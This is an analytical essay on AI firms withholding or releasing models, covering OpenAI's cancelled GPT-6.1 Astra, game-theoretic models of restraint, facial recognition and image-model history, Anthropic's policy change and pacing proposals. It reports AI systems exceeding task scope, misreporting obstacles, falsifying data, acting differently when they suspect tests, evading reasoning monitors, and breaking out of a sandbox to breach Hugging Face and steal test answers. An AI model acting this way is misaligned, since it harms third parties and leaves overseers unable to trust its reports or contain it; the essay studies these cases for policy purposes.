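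Clear instructions therefore reduced the failures about thirtyfold, much as stating the rules had helped Voroshilov's simulated asset manager. But users rarely list everything an agent must not do, and even a rate of two in 500 would mean 40 attacks in every 10,000 such tasks. Astra often considered the limits of its task before breaking them. It also often asked for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%).

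Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the institute's results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. The institute was still investigating this, and noted that in earlier incidents other firms' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

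### What a firm's own tests can miss

OpenAI and the institute reached different results partly because their tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI planted two systems close to the assigned target, while the institute simulated an internet full of other people's software. A firm that designs a test around its last accident may learn only whether that accident would happen again.

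OpenAI acknowledged this on 9 September, when it added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It had launched Astra six days earlier, calling it the world's most intelligent and aligned model. Transformer, a publication about AI, called that claim irresponsible given the institute's findings. It quoted Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the summer's attack, who suspected that OpenAI was suppressing specific misbehaviours without changing the drives behind them.

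OpenAI had a good answer to part of this criticism. It had not built training exercises to match the planted-flag test, and it wrote the tests with blocked commands and warnings after Astra had finished training. Astra could not have learned the answers to those two tests in advance, but it might still have learned to behave well when it suspected a test.

Apollo Research, which also tested Astra before release, had this worry. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, in 41% of Apollo's samples, and 51% at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

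OpenAI tried to correct for this awareness in its Codex simulation by excluding tasks in which either model had written anything suggesting it suspected a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is evidence that Astra's behaviour really improved, but the correction can only exclude tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra reveals less of its reasoning than Sol.

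The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a firm's own tests can still be useful. OpenAI wanted to release the model but found a reason not to in its own tests. A firm has an interest in passing its own tests, so outsiders can trust a failure more than a pass. They need tests that the firm did not design to confirm a pass.

GPT-6.2 Astra is an example, although it concerns misuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which before the launch supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so another layer of protection was already covering the weakness SecureBio found.

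### Whether the bar held

GPT-6.2 Astra is the best test of whether OpenAI kept to its standard. Jain had said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on scope and reporting, so the natural step is to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model OpenAI had released.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within scope, compared with GPT-6 Astra | Worse | About the same or better |
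| Reporting its own work, compared with GPT-6 Astra | Worse | Worse at mentioning known obstacles |
| OpenAI's decision | Cancelled | Released |

The standard on scope seems to have held. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

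OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles it knew about, such as a missing file, from its reports. This resembles one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, but developers who build their own products may not use the same instructions.

The two failures may differ in seriousness. Claiming to have read a missing file is worse than not mentioning that it is missing, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have made more of these false claims. OpenAI may also have been looking harder for omissions by November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published nine days after the cancellation, lists a test called Blocker Deception, as does its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 was clearly better or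 OpenAI accepted a similar fault the second time. OpenAI evidently did not require every honesty score to match or beat the previous model's.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both changes make its good results on scope harder to trust. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores amount to losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and challenges to become harder as models improve.

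A standard based on the previous model also allows its failures to continue. GPT-6 Astra tried to bypass 19% of the warnings in OpenAI's test, so a successor could do the same and count as no worse. If OpenAI also allows small declines between versions, they can add up. If each of four successive versions misreports 10% more often than the one before, the last will misreport 46% more often than the original model. A fixed limit on the rate of each failure would prevent this.

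### Restraint or timing

The cancellation became public at a convenient moment for OpenAI. AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day, as Beaumont noted, and technology companies faced new pressure to answer for the abuse of their models. OpenAI was also about to hold its annual developer conference. Its agents had recently caused a series of security incidents, so the company had good reason to want to look careful.

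The timing is better evidence about the announcement than about the decision. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the day, although companies sometimes give stories to newspapers. The news also wasn't entirely flattering, since OpenAI had to admit that its newest model was more deceptive than the one before.

OpenAI also gave up fairly little by cancelling the release, since it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and had a replacement for GPT-6.1 within about seven weeks. The decision would have been stronger evidence of commitment if OpenAI had expected to wait a year or had been losing customers to a rival.

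The other explanations considered for Google and Apple fit this case poorly. OpenAI's main business is selling models like GPT-6.1 Astra, so the model did not threaten it. The model was expected to be more capable, and no report cited the cost of running it as a reason for the cancellation. OpenAI probably would have released GPT-6.1 Astra if the model had stayed within scope and reported its work honestly. OpenAI may have been stricter because it feared a scandal if another agent broke into somebody's systems, but that fear came from the model's behaviour.

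The experts quoted by Science Media Centre welcomed the decision but wanted more. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would let a carmaker sell a vehicle whose brakes it knew sometimes failed. The comparison also applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was selling despite its known failures. Baronchelli added that testing agents individually does not always predict how they will behave in groups, and that the information released did not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

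Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the cancellation a small step and asked for government-led regulation. In his view, talk of slowing down has changed little. Barez wanted independent oversight of such decisions and evidence that any fix works beyond the tests that revealed the problem. Otherwise, OpenAI could train the next model to pass the two failed evaluations without making it more trustworthy elsewhere.

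## Whether holding back reduces harm when rivals release

OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra from its own customers, but it could not stop another company from selling a model with the same faults. If a rival does so, holding back changes who causes the harm but does not prevent it. The outcome may even be worse if the firm that holds back leaves the market to a less careful one.

### Why firms release when both would rather wait

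Suppose two firms have each built a model they cannot fully control. Each must decide whether to release its model without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs in this table are invented. The first number in each cell is Firm A's and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B withholds | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A withholds** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm A releases** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both firms wait, they do fairly well, because they keep the public's trust and have time to improve their models. If only one releases, it wins the customers. If both release, they split the customers and suffer from the resulting scandals.

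If Firm B waits, Firm A gets 3 by releasing and 2 by waiting. If Firm B releases, Firm A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Whatever Firm B does, Firm A does better by releasing, and Firm B can reason the same way. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait does not solve it, because each firm gains a point by breaking the promise.

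A penalty for releasing can solve this problem. If a bad release would set each firm back by more than 1 through lawsuits or lost reputation, both do better by waiting, whatever the other does. But the penalty has to fall on both. If it is 1.5 for a famous firm and nothing for a start-up, the start-up still does better by releasing, even though the famous firm waits.

| | Start-up withholds | Start-up releases |
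|---|---|---|
| **Famous firm withholds** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Famous firm releases** | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, 1 |

The famous firm now waits, the start-up releases, and the public gets the product from the company with less to lose.

A law can lead all firms to hold back if the expected penalty for an unlawful release exceeds the gain from it. If regulators catch one unlawful release in ten, the fine must be more than ten times that gain.

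Firms may also restrain each other if they expect to face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each firm withholds until the other releases, and always releases after that. If d is the chance that each round is followed by another, withholding is worth 2 a round, or 2 / (1 − d) in total. Releasing first is worth 3 now and 1 in each later round, or 3 + d / (1 − d) in total. Withholding is therefore worth at least as much as releasing first if d is at least one half. But each firm must see what the other has done, which is difficult when the models are kept inside the companies.

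These payoffs don't count harm to the public. Suppose a technology does 10 units of harm a month once anyone sells it, and one firm's restraint delays its sale by three months, preventing 30 units. If people also use those months to prepare, and so reduce the harm to 8 units a month for the next five years, they prevent another 120. A short delay can therefore be worth a lot, but only if people use it to prepare. Landolt and colleagues similarly concluded that withholding a model from everyone gave defenders no advantage against hackers.

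### Google, Clearview AI and facial recognition

In December 2018 Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced that its cloud business would not sell a general-purpose facial recognition service "before working through important technology and policy questions", as SC Media reported. Walker added that some other companies had chosen differently. Fox News took this as a dig at Amazon, which was already selling facial recognition to customers including American police forces.

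Google's restraint therefore did not delay the availability of the kind of product it declined to sell. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that Walker had not named the questions Google wanted answered, or told police and military customers whether they would be excluded. Without a list of questions, nobody outside Google could help answer them or tell when Google had finished.

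Clearview AI, a New York start-up, went much further than Amazon. In January 2020 the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill revealed that the company had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other websites. A police officer could upload a picture of a stranger and get back other pictures of the same person, with links to where they had appeared. According to Clearview, more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the service in the previous year.

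In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built a tool for identifying people by their faces but held it back because people could use it in a very bad way. The public then had about eight years before police were widely using a product like Clearview's. Congress passed no law on facial recognition in that time. In May 2019 San Francisco banned its own agencies from using the technology, but the ban did not affect what companies could build or sell elsewhere.

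In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least for a time. Most of the famous firms were now holding back, but Clearview carried on, which is the outcome in the second table. Few people had heard of Clearview, so it had no reputation to protect, and its rivals' caution left it with more of the market.

Some of the harm that followed is well documented. In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, and held him for nearly a week. A Louisiana sheriff's office had relied on a false match from Clearview. Data protection authorities in several European countries ruled that the company had collected people's faces unlawfully. But police have also used Clearview to identify victims of child abuse.

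Laws limited Clearview more than its competitors' restraint did. Since 2008, well before Schmidt's remark, Illinois has required companies to get consent before collecting people's biometric data. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under that law, and in a 2022 settlement the company agreed to stop selling its face database to most private businesses in the United States. Since February 2025, more than six years after Walker's announcement, the EU's AI Act has banned building such databases by untargeted scraping.

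Google's decision may still have prevented some harm. Clearview sold mainly to the police, whereas a cheap service from Google would have let ordinary software developers, including stalkers who can program, identify people by their faces. Nobody can measure how many people the decision protected, and Amazon's service was available to many of the same developers.

### Imagen and Stable Diffusion

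Google announced Imagen, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, in May 2022. Saharia, Chan and colleagues explained in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* why they were not releasing the code or a public demonstration. People could misuse the program, and part of its training data came from LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web that contained pornography and racist slurs. Imagen also tended to show people with lighter skin and to follow Western stereotypes about which jobs men and women do.

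Three months later, on 22 August, Stability AI officially released the weights of Stable Diffusion. It had trained the model on images from LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same organisation, so the model had the kind of problem that Google had given as a reason to wait. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off on their own computers.

Three months is about half the time students needed to copy GPT-2. Google spent its time partly on its own product, adding a very limited version of Imagen to AI Test Kitchen in November 2022. Nobody fixed the data that the makers of the two models had used. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection only after this report, and published a cleaned version in 2024.

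The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery online, found 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in one month in 2023. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The charity reported that offenders were using openly available models, which they could run and modify without anyone monitoring them.

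Google's restraint did not prevent this, but a release probably would not have prevented it either. A filtered, hosted version of Imagen would have given people a safer alternative, which many ordinary users would probably have taken, but the offenders wanted a model without filters. Publishing Imagen's weights in May could have made the problem worse, and the clearest benefit of Google's caution is that it did not add another such model.

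Stable Diffusion also put pressure on more cautious firms. OpenAI had kept its image generator, DALL·E 2, behind a waiting list, which it dropped on 28 September, five weeks after Stability AI's release. OpenAI said it had improved its safeguards, which may well be true, but by then people it turned away could use Stable Diffusion instead. Google launched Bard under similar pressure after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

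In both cases, the firm that held back controlled neither the length of the delay nor how others used it. Restraint would have been more useful if Google had published the questions it wanted answered or paid someone to clean the data.

### What a withheld model can still do

Withholding a model from the public also leaves some risk in place, because the firm usually keeps using it internally. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with such use at OpenAI, which was running the hacking test ExploitGym. OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the safeguards its products use.

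OpenAI (2026) reported that the test environment had no direct internet access. The models broke out of it, reached the internet, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then got into Hugging Face's live systems and took the answers from its database. OpenAI found no sign that the models had any aim beyond doing well on the test.

They also entered four accounts on four other online services, using two of the accounts in the attack and only reading the other two. OpenAI later found that its models had entered a few more such accounts during other tests. It reported no evidence of wider damage to those services.

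One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI meant only for internal use. It was fully closed on Solaiman's scale of release options, but it still took part in a break-in at another company. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

Other firms had similar problems that summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that OpenAI's agents had also breached internal systems and set up their own message board, and that Anthropic and Meta separately reported models escaping from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during hacking tests. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use then.

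Withholding a model removes most of the risk that people will misuse it, if the firm's security holds, but the model's own behaviour remains a risk wherever it is running. That behaviour can harm people who were never the firm's customers.

Internal use involves fewer conversations than a public launch, but each one may be more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a public product handles 100 million tasks a day and escapes its limits in one of every 100 million. A laboratory runs 10,000 tests a day on a stronger model with its safeguards off, and the model escapes in one of every 10,000. Each would then cause one escape a day on average.

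This complicates the advice to wait and test. A firm has to run a model without safeguards to learn the full extent of what it can do, as OpenAI was doing. Firms should still test as much, but they need to contain a test about as carefully as a launch. OpenAI accepted slower research in return for stricter controls on its systems.

Other firms' caution also made the attack harder to investigate. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face first tried using Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safety rules blocked much of the work. Hugging Face then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders after the attack, though joining earlier would have been more useful.

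### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic had a policy that came close to making control a condition of release. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if those safeguards fell behind.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research group GovAI, describes how an exception to the promise grew. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being on the way to causing a global catastrophe. The second also let Anthropic loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

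Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason that matches the cell of the first table where one firm waits and the other releases. It argues that if careful firms paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful firms would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

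Anthropic's experience suggests the game is a little too pessimistic, because one firm's rules can change what its rivals do. In the post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that eventually did so, and say the frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU. But copying a rival's document is much easier than joining it in a pause, and no rival had yet had to do that.

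Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other firms and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but such tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A firm in this position may take precautions itself, as Anthropic did, but it has weak evidence to persuade a competitor.

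The new policy makes some commitments depend on other firms:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches their safeguards.
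- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The second commitment resembles the strategy that sustains cooperation in the repeated game. It is hard to trigger because every competitor must give strong evidence of good safeguards. If each of five competitors independently had a 90% chance of doing so, all five would do so only 59% of the time. The first commitment lapses once Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. Both commitments may therefore fail to apply in a close race between several firms, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

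Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and might give other firms an excuse to weaken their own promises. The lost promise worried them less than it worried some other critics, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. They became more favourable mainly because the new policy makes Anthropic more open. The company has to publish safety goals and regular risk reports that explain why it is going ahead. The reports also cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than the public ones. Anthropic still writes most of the assessment itself. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also made the change because the old rule rewarded it for denying that a model was dangerous, since admitting the danger could halt its work.

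### Amodei's proposals for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He argued for this because AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and because in that summer's attack on Hugging Face a group of agents had pursued a goal with what he considered fanatical devotion. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

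Amodei also explained what firms should do with the time. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Current models do show it, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. His answer is better than the one Google gave about facial recognition, because he identified the problem and explained why people could make progress on it now.

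His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic committed, without waiting for anyone else, to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Next, firms in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. In the game, conditional restraint requires each firm to be able to check what its rivals are doing, and evaluators would make that possible.

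*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider measures to pace progress. Amodei still opposed a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The speed limit directly addresses models that a firm has not released. For a set time after training a new frontier model, the firm could not use it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. The game would predict roughly this gap, because a firm that binds only itself bears the whole disadvantage of waiting and so waits for less time than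 it would like everyone to.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered a 14-day wait between model generations hopelessly inadequate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits because they assume that each wait delays the next generation by its full length, but researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

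Anthropic also made a larger sacrifice by delaying the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. So two close rivals slowed down within a few months, after Anthropic had argued in February that it could not promise to do so alone. Fear of becoming the next Hugging Face story may have made both more reluctant to continue. Delays of a few weeks also set a company back far less than the open-ended pause that Anthropic had refused to guarantee.

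Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, told Axios that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A leading firm has less to lose from a slowdown that applies to everyone, since it keeps its lead. This is a reason for someone other than the leading firm to set the pace, but it doesn't make Amodei's warning false.

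In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey a new safety law. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but insufficient. It raises the cost of release most for firms that can afford to pay, so on its own it may produce the second table's result, in which the famous firm waits while the start-up releases.

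### Antitrust law and the White House Accord

An agreement to wait would give both firms in the game their preferred outcome, but competition law makes such agreements risky. When rivals agree to hold back a product, customers get less choice, and courts cannot assume that safety was the motive. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

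On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Firms can each slow down for their own reasons, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, without agreeing to anything. But when firms repeatedly choose whether to hold back, the arrangement that works best is for each to make its restraint conditional on the others'. That is also one of the hardest arrangements to defend in court, because the more clearly a firm states the condition, the more it may look like a deal.

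On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes voluntary standards that include independent audits and protection against models entering systems they should not. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later legislation.

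The accord is only "morally binding", so a firm faces no legal penalty for breaking it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The criticism is fair, since the accord does not ask any firm to hold back a model. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord's audits could still help, because firms that can check one another's safeguards have less reason to assume the worst about their rivals, but this depends on whether the public, or at least the other firms, will see the results.

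### Chinese tests for release

Chinese law already makes a form of behaviour control a condition of release. The country's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment before a firm offers the public a service that could influence opinion. In 2024 the national standards committee TC260 published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which sets out what firms must test. The document became the basis for a national standard in 2025.

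| What the firm tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a firm from passing the others with a model that refuses everything. The 31 risks include discrimination, privacy breaches and the theft of trade secrets. They also include content the government regards as subversive or harmful to the country's image, so much of the control the law requires is political censorship.

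The tests are lenient as a safety standard. A model passes even if it answers 15 of the 300 questions it ought to refuse. At that rate, a model that received a million such requests a day would answer 50,000 of them. Samples this small also cannot rule out rarer failures, which matter most for weapons or serious crime. The questions test what a model writes, which reveals little about what an agent would do with access to a computer.

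The law does change how firms compete, because every company that wants to serve the Chinese public has to meet the standard. A company that delays a launch to meet it does not lose those customers to a rival that skipped it. The pass marks also give all the companies the same target, which Google's unnamed questions and Anthropic's ambiguous thresholds did not.

China's generative AI rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory could run a test like OpenAI's without passing any of these checks. The rules also do little to control a Chinese model once someone abroad has downloaded its weights.
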